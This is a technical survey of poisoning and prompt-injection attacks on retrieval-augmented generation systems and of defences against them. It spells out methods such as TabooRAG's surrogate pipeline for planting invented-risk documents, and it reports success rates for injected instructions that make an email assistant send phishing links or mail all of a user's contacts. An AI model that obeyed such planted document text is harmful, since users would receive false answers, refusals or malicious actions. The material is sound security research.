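A plain instruction needs no optimisation against any generator, so the attacker can use the same text against all of them. Chang and colleagues tested this with their command to reply "Yes". They inserted one document per query into each of eleven collections, giving each document a ten-token prefix so that it would be retrieved, and ran the system with twelve open models. They counted an attack as successful if the system replied "Yes" with the document in the collection but not without it.

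They describe the success rate as "often close to 1", but their figure shows a much wider spread. The 132 combinations of model and collection range from 0.1 to 1 and average 0.65. Only 25 of them reach 0.9, while 40 are at 0.5 or below. The averages for each model are:

| Model | Released | Average over 11 collections | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, six sizes | 2025 | 69–83% | 10–100% |
| Llama-3 8B, instruction-tuned | 2024 | 69% | 30–100% |
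| Llama-3 8B, base | 2024 | 56% | 30–80% |
| Llama-3 3B, instruction-tuned | 2024 | 53% | 10–100% |
| Llama-3 3B, base | 2024 | 35% | 10–70% |
| Vicuna-13B | 2023 | 66% | 40–100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2023 | 51% | 10–80% |

Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions, followed the command more often than their base versions. Larger models were not consistently safer. The smallest Qwen3 model followed the command most often of the twelve models, but Vicuna-13B followed it more often than Vicuna-7B.

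Chang and colleagues attribute the low rates on MS MARCO to weaker retrieval, which is plausible because their prefix was least reliable there. But success was slightly lower on HotpotQA and FEVER, at 53% and 48%, even though the system retrieved almost every document. On those collections, the generators often received the command but didn't follow it. FEVER's queries are factual claims to check. The test left out claims to which the clean system already replied "Yes", so those that remained may be mostly claims that the clean documents contradict, and a generator may be harder to sway on those. On DBPedia, average success was 93%.

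### The same instruction can work on one model and fail on its sibling

The content of the command also affects how well it transfers between language models. Shafran and colleagues told six generators from 2023 and 2024 to ignore the other documents and refuse to answer. With Contriever and Natural Questions, the command to refuse for lack of information worked on 73% to 87% of queries across the six generators. The command to refuse because of possible harm worked on 82% with Vicuna-7b but only 21% with Mistral. The system prompt already allows a refusal for lack of information, which may be why all six generators obeyed that command.

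Differences can be just as large between two models from one company. In their email experiments, Chang and colleagues placed several malicious texts directly in the context of an email assistant, which removes retrieval as a cause of failure. They ran the assistant with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024:

| Effect of the text | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant gives a fixed answer | 4% | 0% |
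| Assistant sends an email with a phishing link | 77% | 87% |
| Assistant copies the malicious text into that email | 1% | 83% |
| Assistant emails all of the user's contacts | 100% | 47% |
| Assistant runs a malicious program | 2% | 4% |

Chang and colleagues think GPT-4o is more cautious about openly harmful text but more willing to complete routine email tasks. An attacker who tested the self-copying text on GPT-4o mini would wrongly expect it to work on GPT-4o. For the mass mailing, a test on the smaller model would underestimate the risk to the larger one.

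The fixed-answer text almost never worked on the email assistant, although the open models followed a similar command about two-thirds of the time. The change of model may not be the only reason. An email assistant reads documents through tools and can take several steps before it answers, while the open models received the documents and the question in one prompt.

### Do newer models ignore instructions in documents?

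Some do, depending on how the attacker presents the instruction. Li, Wang and colleagues tested two existing attacks on their nine generators. One of them, MutedRAG, which Suo, Shang and colleagues published in 2025, puts the query in front of a command to do something plainly harmful, in the hope that the generator will refuse the command and leave the user's question unanswered. This blocked 68% to 75% of queries with Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, but only 2% to 23% with the other eight generators, which date from 2025 and 2026. With GPT-5.2 as the generator, the system still retrieved 82% to 100% of the documents, but GPT-5.2 nearly always disregarded the command and answered the question.

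The other attack, WDoS, comes from SafeRAG, a 2025 benchmark. For each query, the attacker writes a warning that the retrieved material is distorted and includes in it an instruction to refuse. On HotpotQA, the attack blocked between 82% and 99% of queries, depending on which of the nine generators was used. With GPT-5.2, it blocked 88%.

WDoS did much worse on the other two datasets, with success rates of 9% to 43%, mainly because the system often failed to retrieve the document. For GPT-5.2, the system retrieved the document for 36% of queries on Natural Questions and 16% on MS MARCO, and the attack blocked 25% and 8.5% of queries. The document therefore worked about 69% and 52% of the time when it was retrieved. Newer generators are better at ignoring an irrelevant command, but many still obey one that looks like sensible advice about the documents. Filters that look for injected instructions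 catch most documents of this kind.

### False claims in fluent text

Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, using GPT-5.2 to write five documents per question. On MS MARCO, the system gave the chosen false answer for 49% to 59% of questions, depending on which of the nine generators it used. This ten-point range is much narrower than those for instructions, as one would expect if a plausible falsehood works because generators rely on the documents they are given, rather than because of a peculiarity of one model.

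However, five documents can fill the whole prompt. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested AuthChain, a 2025 method that uses one document and strengthens it with a chain of supporting evidence and signs of authority. On MS MARCO, it produced the false answer for only 12% to 18% of questions, again with little variation between generators.

Song and colleagues tested each *AdversarialCoT* document on the same model that had guided its revision, so their success rates are not evidence of transfer.

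### Making a harmless question look dangerous

Li, Wang and colleagues designed their own attack, TabooRAG, specifically to transfer. Like jamming, it aims to cause a refusal, but it uses neither odd tokens nor instructions. Instead, the document links the subject of the question to an invented risk so that the generator refuses to answer. In the museum example, it might claim that the opening hours are confidential because of a security investigation. The risk can involve physical harm, social bias or legal compliance.

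The attacker can't query the target and knows neither of its models. A surrogate system takes its place:

1. A language model, the writer, invents four competing documents to stand in for the target's collection. Two answer the question, correctly or not, and two discuss the subject without answering it.
2. The writer summarises the question by topic, intent and keywords, and looks up strategies that have already worked for similar questions.
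3. It writes a document that opens with a rewording of the question, to help retrieval, and supports the invented risk with details such as recent dates and named files or events.
4. A surrogate embedding model compares the document with the four competitors. The document passes if fewer than three of them score higher.
5. A surrogate generator answers the question from all five documents, and another language model judges whether the answer is a refusal. If either test fails, the writer receives a record of the failure and tries again.

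Each question gets at most two rounds of 20 attempts, and the average was about seven. When a document passes both tests, the program adds its strategy to the library for later questions, and the attacker inserts the document into the target's collection.

In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 was both the writer and the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the surrogate generator and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small was the surrogate embedding model. The target system used Contriever, so the documents also had to transfer between embedding models. With GPT-5.2 as the target generator, the system retrieved 82% of the documents on Natural Questions, 71% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. Knowing the target's embedding model would have helped little, since in a separate test with Qwen3-32B as the writer, retrieval was 83% with a small BGE model as the surrogate and 85% with Contriever itself.

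### How well does TabooRAG transfer?

Li, Wang and colleagues used each of the nine generators in turn as the surrogate and tested the resulting documents on all nine, with questions from Natural Questions. The last two columns are averages over the other eight generators:

| Generator | Released | Surrogate and target are both this model | This model is the target | This model is the surrogate |
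|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | 78% | 57% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | 54% | 63% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 73% | 56% | 72% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 2025 | 58% | 63% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | 81% | 73% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 91% | 72% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 65% | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2026 | 69% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 66% | 59% | 64% |

On average, the documents blocked about 70% of queries on the model that served as the surrogate and 63% on the others. The rates for pairs of different models range from 42% to 85%. The average blocking rate therefore falls by about seven percentage points when the documents are used against another generator, compared with 44 for Shafran and colleagues' token strings. The three models from 2026 were about as easy to block as the older ones. GPT-5.2 is the only one of the nine models whose weights are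 not public, so the results are weaker evidence about proprietary systems.

Documents optimised against Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, the two hardest models to sway, transferred best to other models. This may be because a document has to be more convincing to make these two refuse, and so works more easily on others. That explanation is only a guess, because the remaining seven models show no clear relationship between difficulty and transfer.

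Some of the failures on Natural Questions are retrieval failures. Differences between generators are easier to see on HotpotQA, where the system retrieved every document when GPT-5.2 was the target. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the surrogate, success on HotpotQA ranged from 61% on Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 95% on GPT-5.2, so generators still differ considerably in how they respond to a document they have read.

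GPT-5.2 wrote the text in all of these tests, so the transfer might come from its skill as a writer and not from the surrogate. When Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole comparison with Qwen3-32B as the writer, the average success rate for pairs of different models was again 63%. The rate fell by 11 percentage points on GPT-5.2 and nine on DeepSeek-V3.2 but rose on some other targets, including Gemma-3-12B. The attack therefore doesn't depend on having GPT-5.2 write the text.

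The surrogate does seem to help. The library contains only strategies that have made the surrogate refuse, and removing the library lowered success on GPT-5.2 from 76% to 46%. Strategies also carried over between writers and datasets. Li, Wang and colleagues gave five weaker writers the library that GPT-5.2 had built on HotpotQA, and their success on Natural Questions rose by 8 to 14 points. But these tests don't show how often a first draft would work if the attacker never used a surrogate.

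### Do safety-trained models share refusal triggers?

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that developers train their models to refuse in similar circumstances, so a risk that makes one model refuse is likely to make others refuse too.

One analysis tested whether the same documents succeed on different language models. It covered only documents that the system had retrieved, 330 in total. This restriction matters because an unretrieved document fails on every model and would make the models look more alike than they are. The researchers subtracted each model's average success rate on each dataset from its individual results, then calculated how the differences correlated between models.

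The largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of correlations measures how strongly the models vary together. If every pair of nine models had the same correlation r, it would be

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + 8r$$

For unrelated models, λ₁ would be close to 1, and random variation in a sample of this size would rarely take it above 1.37. The observed value was 3.29, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.29. The pattern remained when the researchers left out the surrogate, kept only one model from each family, or accounted for the words and short phrases in each question and document. Models therefore tend to refuse on the same documents, but the correlation is moderate, and each model's response still varies a good deal independently of the others.

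Shared safety training is one possible reason for this, but there are others. Some documents may be more convincing than others, and the clean documents may contain little evidence for answering some questions, which would make any generator less likely to answer them.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran two other tests that help distinguish a safety refusal from a lack of information. The system prompt included an instruction to say "I don't know" if the generator couldn't find an answer, and 212 of the blocked responses were "I don't know" answers. When the researchers removed the instruction, 206 of those 212 became explicit refusals. In the second test, they examined the activations of five open models. For each model, they calculated the direction that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers, and measured how far different attacks moved the activations along it. TabooRAG moved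 them towards refusal in all five models. Instruction attacks did so in Llama-3-8B but had much less effect on the newer models.

These results suggest that the models respond to the invented risk, but they don't establish that safety training is the cause, because all nine generators have had it. A direct test would include a model without safety training. If the same documents blocked that model's answers just as often, a tendency to treat the text of documents as true would explain the results better than shared rules about refusal.

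One of the robustness tests also only partly fits the theory. If caution makes the models vulnerable, a prompt that emphasises safety should make them more vulnerable. When Li, Wang and colleagues switched to a safety-focused prompt template, the success rate rose from 62% to 81% on Llama-3-8B and from 64% to 75% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But it fell on five of the nine generators, including from 69% to 57% on Qwen3.5-35B. One possible explanation is that the prompt makes some models more likely to discount the document, while making others more cautious about answering the question.

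## How much of the attack survives in a complete system with defences?

An attacker who knows neither of the target's models needs the same document to transfer to both the target's embedding model and its generator. Suppose the system retrieves the document for 30% of queries, and the document would change the answer to 60% of queries if it were in the prompt. If the two events are independent, the attack succeeds on 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of queries.

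### Why the two rates may not multiply

Multiplying the two rates is exact when both come from one system and the second counts only documents that this system retrieved. It becomes an assumption when the rates come from separate tests, such as when one study measures retrieval on an unfamiliar embedding model and another puts documents straight into the prompt of an unfamiliar generator. With rates of 30% and 60%, the true result could be as low as 0%, if the system retrieves the document only for queries where the document has no effect, or as high as 30%.

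Differences between queries probably push the result above 18%. When a collection holds few documents on a subject, the competition level is low, so an adversarial document is easier to retrieve. The generator also sees less evidence against it. With invented numbers:

| Relevant clean documents | Share of queries | Retrieval rate | Effect if in the prompt | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
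| Few | 50% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Many | 50% | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| All queries | 100% | 30% | 60% | 24% |

The two parts of a document can also affect each other. In Chang and colleagues' tests on AI agents, the same injected instruction worked up to 26 percentage points more often with one retrieval part than with another, even though the system always retrieved the document in both cases.

*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) measures how often a fluent adversarial document is retrieved and how often the system endorses its false answer. The attack takes the genuine passage that ranks first for a known query, edits it using Contriever's weights, and has a language model add a sentence containing a false claim. With one such document per query among 361,000 Natural Questions passages, the document ranked in the top ten for 84.6% of queries, and the system endorsed the false answer for 57.5%. About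 68% of the retrieved documents therefore led to the false answer, assuming the generator read all ten results.

Success at 10 averaged 64.7% on embedding models the attacker had not used, including commercial ones. If 68% of those documents also worked, the attack would succeed on about 44% of queries. The documents transferred far better than HotFlip's passages, probably because the attacker knows the query and starts from a page already relevant to it.

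The measured success rate depends on the test conditions as well as the attack. Qian reran PoisonedRAG with one document per question instead of five and had GPT-4 judge whether the system endorsed the false answer. The success rate was 48%, compared with 97% in the original paper. The collection and the false answers also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the number of documents alone.

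### Reworded queries

Users rarely type the exact query an attacker expected, and some systems reword queries before searching. Rewording does little to stop retrieval. In Chang and colleagues' tests, it lowered success at 5 by less than ten points on most datasets. It weakens an answer part made of tuned tokens much more. When queries were paraphrased, Shafran and colleagues' jamming documents usually still reached the prompt but jammed at most 16% of the queries. An answer part in plain language should suffer less, because its meaning doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question.

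Rewording queries as a defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Shafran and colleagues found that, depending on the generator, 5% to 14% of queries lost their answer after a paraphrase, while 6% to 10% gained one. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. GPT-4-Turbo translated a question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7b then treated it as a question about Passover. Each paraphrase also adds a call to a language model, which can take several seconds.

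The system could paraphrase its documents instead. This cut jamming to under 10% in every case, because it replaced most of the tuned tokens with ordinary text. But the operator would have to run a language model over the whole collection, which Shafran and colleagues consider unrealistic. A faithful paraphrase would also preserve any false claim in a document.

### Chunks and changing collections

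Many systems split long documents into chunks and give each chunk its own vector. A split could separate the part that gets a document retrieved from the part that changes the answer. Most documents in these studies are too short for this to be a serious obstacle, since a copied question and a thirty-word falsehood usually fit in one chunk. Ben-Tov and Sharif's Harry Potter passages often survived chunking, but the attacker had optimised them on the system's own embedding model. It is still unknown how well documents survive chunking when they are transferred from a different model.

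Chunking should do more harm to the attack that hides a document by appending ten tokens. In one example from Li, Cao and colleagues, the tokens follow an article of about 7,000 characters. A system that split this article would put the tokens only in the last chunk, so it could still find the other chunks.

Slow re-indexing only delays the effect of a finished document. Other people may add or change documents on the same subject in the meantime, but Shafran and colleagues did not test how such changes affect a jamming document.

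### Keyword search alongside embeddings

Hybrid search runs a keyword search, usually BM25, next to the embedding search and merges the two rankings. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) uses a common way of merging them, called reciprocal rank fusion. It takes the top 100 results from each search and gives a document the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_{j} \frac{1}{60 + r_j(d)}$$

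where r_j(d) is the document's rank in search j. A document that is missing from one list gets nothing for that list. Three documents might score as follows:

| Document | Embedding rank | Keyword rank | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd tokens tuned to the embedding model | 1 | Not in the top 100 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary page on the subject | 20 | 20 | 0.025 |
| Copied query with a false answer | 3 | 1 | 0.032 |

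The tuned document falls behind a page that neither search ranked highly. This fits the result in *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), where mixing BM25 with embedding search blocked every gradient-guided attack in the experiments. Gradients from an embedding model carry no information about BM25, so those attacks did not optimise for the right keywords.

The copied query ranks first because it contains every keyword. Hybrid search may therefore favour the simplest attack while stopping more elaborate ones. Its effect on Chang and colleagues' optimised prefixes is harder to predict, since they contain some words on the query's subject. Chang and colleagues did not test the prefixes against hybrid search or rerankers, so their near-perfect retrieval rates apply only to systems that search by embeddings alone.

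### Rerankers

A reranker reads each candidate together with the query, which makes it too slow for a whole collection but usually more accurate than comparing vectors. In Qian's test, adding a reranker lowered success at 10 (the share of adversarial documents that reached the top ten) from 84.6% to 73.2%, and combining it with hybrid search lowered it to 67.3%.

Those documents were fluent and on topic, so a reranker was unlikely to rank them low. An unrelated command with a short prefix would probably do worse, though no test has confirmed this. Copying the query worked against a reranker in the EMPRA experiments. RIPRAG succeeded against a complete system that included a reranker, although its attacker could train on that system's answers.

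Rerankers offer less protection against an attacker who wants to hide a document. Suppose the first search passes 100 candidates to the reranker. If an attack moves a document from 20th place to 60th, a good reranker may lift it back to the top, but if the attack moves it to 120th, the reranker never receives it.

Li, Cao and colleagues tested their hiding attack on two combinations of embedding model and reranker. The table shows ranking quality (nDCG, from 0 to 100), averaged over their four datasets:

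| Embedding model and reranker | Candidates | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3, BGE reranker | 25 | 14.4 | 13.2 |
| BGE-M3, BGE reranker | 50 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| BGE-M3, BGE reranker | 100 | 17.2 | 16.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma, Qwen3 reranker | 25 | 21.8 | 20.4 |
| EmbeddingGemma, Qwen3 reranker | 50 | 24.1 | 22.0 |
| EmbeddingGemma, Qwen3 reranker | 100 | 26.8 | 24.8 |

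Ranking quality fell by 5% to 8%, so the effect survives reranking but is small. The figures don't show how much of the loss came from documents dropping out of the candidates and how much from the reranker, which also processes the ten added tokens and may score a document lower because of them. Passing on more candidates should let the reranker recover more documents, but the loss shrank only with the BGE pair, from 8% to 5%.

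### More documents in the prompt

An operator can also dilute an adversarial document by retrieving more clean ones. Shafran and colleagues varied the number of retrieved documents for two generators, using up to 50 queries and the refusal that cites a lack of information:

| Generator | 3 documents | 5 documents | 7 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 60% | 66% | 59% | 51% |
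| Vicuna-7b | 72% | 39% | 38% | 26% |

Jamming fell by almost two-thirds on Vicuna-7b but only slightly on Llama-2-7b. Longer prompts take more compute, and seven documents sometimes did not fit in the prompt with these older models. Retrieving more documents also lowers the score an adversarial document needs to enter the prompt. That made little difference here, because the query copied into each adversarial document already got nearly all of them retrieved, but it could help a document that transfers poorly.

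*DenialRAG* (2026) tests its attack against several defences that change how the generator uses the retrieved documents. RobustRAG divides the passages into groups, has the generator answer from each group separately and combines the answers by voting. If four museum pages give ten o'clock as the opening time and one false page gives nine, the vote gives ten. This works only while malicious passages affect a minority of the groups, so it suits a single adversarial document better than PoisonedRAG's five. It may also lose a correct answer that appears on only one page, and it needs several calls to the generator. AstuteRAG has the generator check the passages against its internal knowledge, which is little help with details such as a local museum's opening hours.

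Qian combined defences at both stages, including one that isolates passages from each other. The share of queries that received the false answer fell from 57.5% to 25.6%, and responses took six times as long. The strongest configuration reduced the share to 21.3%.

### Filters for unnatural text

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds improbable. If p_i is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it, the perplexity of a text with n tokens is

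$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1} \cdot \frac{1}{p_2} \cdots \frac{1}{p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

A text in which every token had a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. Shafran and colleagues used Llama-2-7b to measure the perplexity of about 680 jamming documents and 250 clean ones. The average was 291 for the jamming documents and 16 for the clean ones.

The reported AUROC for the filter is 0.05. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious document above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.05 would mean that the filter ranks the clean document higher about 95% of the time, which suggests that the evaluation scored low perplexity as suspicious. Reversing the direction gives an AUROC of 0.95.

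Fluent attacks are much harder to catch this way. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) set a perplexity filter to reject about 1% of clean documents. It missed all of PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions but only 6% of the passages Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same template for a medical collection, so the result depends heavily on who or what wrote the text. Li, Lupart and colleagues found that a filter could easily pick out HotFlip's documents on the Quora dataset but struggled to separate their own adversarial documents from genuine top-ranked ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that their documents, which cause vague answers, resist perplexity-based detection.

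A few odd tokens barely change the average perplexity of a long document. Li, Cao and colleagues found that their ten tokens raised the perplexity of every document they altered. But only 3% to 11% of the altered documents, depending on the dataset, exceeded the 100th-highest perplexity in the original collection. That threshold is very high, since it rejects only 100 of more than 50,000 original documents, and a lower one would catch more of the altered documents. A filter that compared each edited page with its previous version might do better, though honest edits can raise perplexity too.

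The attack's success rate also doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to a filter's detection rate. Suppose an attacker prepares 50 documents of odd tokens, of which 5 would work on the target, and 50 fluent ones, of which 30 would work. A filter that catches all the odd-token documents removes half of the total but only 5 of the 35 that would work. In published tests between generators, fluent documents transferred far better than token strings, so perplexity filters tend to remove the documents that were least likely to work.

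### What do published detection rates measure?

RAGuard, another filter, introduced in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), retrieves extra documents and then discards those with unusual perplexity or an unusual similarity to the query. Kumar and Sahaym built their own version and tested it on PoisonedRAG's passages, each of which starts with a copy of the question. They found that the filter was mostly detecting this copied question. It missed 19% of the original passages and 76% after they deleted only the question. The system still retrieved 93% of the shortened passages.

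This matters for other defences because many researchers test them on the same kind of passage. Of the 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined, at least 8 used documents containing the target question, and another 5 used documents that stood out for their length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report the false-positive rate (the share of clean documents that a filter wrongly rejects) at the recommended threshold.

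Kumar and Sahaym measured that rate themselves on four collections. The times are for a desktop processor without a graphics card:

| Defence | What it looks for | Clean documents rejected | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Improbable wording | 0.3% | 503 ms |
| RAGuard | Unusual perplexity or similarity to the query | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| DRS | Unusual directions in a document's vector | 10.3% | 0.4 ms |
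| TrustRAG, first stage | Clusters of similar documents | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| RAGDefender | Clusters and shared terms | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| Contradiction check | Documents that disagree | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |
| Duplicate check | Near-copies | 3.9% | 0.4 ms |

The 9.8% rate applies to each document, so the chance of an error per query is higher. If a system retrieves five clean documents and the errors are independent, the filter discards at least one of them for 40% of queries. If one query in a thousand also retrieves an adversarial document, the filter would reject about 490 clean documents for every attack. Losing one of five documents is often harmless, but not when it is the only one that contains the answer.

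### Training the models to resist

An operator can also use a generator trained to ignore instructions in retrieved documents. StruQ and SecAlign separate the user's instructions from the data and fine-tune the model to follow only those instructions. StruQ trains the model to give the right response even when the data contains an injected instruction. SecAlign also trains it to avoid the response the attacker wants.

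Shafran and colleagues tested both methods with 20 queries. The table shows how often hill-climbed documents, which contain no instruction, jammed the system, averaged over the three target refusals:

| Generator | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 60% | 75% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 35% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 58% | 8% |

StruQ made jamming more common on two of the three generators. It lowered the success of explicit instructions to refuse from 40–70% to 10–25% on Llama-3-8B and Mistral, but on Llama-7B they still worked for 40–60% of queries. SecAlign reduced the success of explicit instructions to 10% or less on all three, but it may also make the model ignore legitimate instructions. Neither method targets documents that simply state a falsehood or an invented risk, as TabooRAG's do.

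Developers can train embedding models against attacks in a similar way. Li, Lupart and colleagues generated 7,000 adversarial documents with their own method and fine-tuned SimLM to treat them as irrelevant. The attack's success rate fell by 7.9% in relative terms, which would reduce a rate of 50% to 46%. Search quality barely changed, with nDCG@10 rising by 0.002. They describe the experiment as preliminary. Because it used the same attack for training and testing, it provides little evidence of protection against other attacks.

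### Limits on edits and checks on sources

Much like slow re-indexing, limits on edits or queries obstruct a hill climb but not an attack that needs only a few attempts or does all its testing on surrogate models. They may also inconvenience ordinary users. The studies of these attacks don't measure how much protection such limits give.

Checking who wrote a document could work against fluent attacks that pass every text filter, because it doesn't depend on how the document reads. A company might index only pages by its own staff, or give more weight to sources with a good record. Indexing only staff pages excludes the reviews, forum posts and customer emails that make some systems useful. Weighting sources by their record requires someone to find out which documents were false and to stop attackers from opening new accounts. Neither defence helps if an attacker takes over a trusted account,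 or if a trusted author is wrong.

Kumar and Sahaym added a score for each source to their own detector. They don't present the result as evidence that the score works, apparently because the sources in their test data revealed which documents were malicious. They also assume that an outside identity provider prevents one person from posing as many.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the figures above come from attacks designed without the defence in mind. Attacks adapted to a known defence often do better. When Chang and colleagues adapted their attack to query paraphrasing, its success rate returned to the original level and sometimes exceeded it. Their adapted attack also defeated the perplexity filter. Qian's adapted attack regained 6.2% in success at 10 against one reranker, presumably in percentage points, so the reranker remained partly effective. Kumar and Sahaym got 97.7%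 of their malicious documents past their own detector and therefore do not claim that it works as a defence.

Some designers of new defences now include such attackers in their tests. In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) slightly disturb each pair of query and passage and measure how unstable the embedding model's response is, because they expect a passage tuned to the model to be less stable than an ordinary one. They rank unstable passages lower and evaluate the defence under adaptive attacks. The method needs an embedding model's gradients, which commercial providers don't normally supply. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) assumes that the system will retrieve malicious documents and tries to neutralise them afterwards. It tests three adaptive strategies on five datasets, mostly with 50 queries each.

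An adaptive test usually gives the attacker knowledge that an outsider may not have. Someone who can't identify the target's embedding model probably can't see its reranker or filters either, and would have to guess at the defences as well as the models. A document tuned to pass one perplexity filter might fail another that uses a different language model. Studies have measured transfer between embedding models and between generators, but there is hardly any evidence on whether a document adapted to one defence also gets past another.
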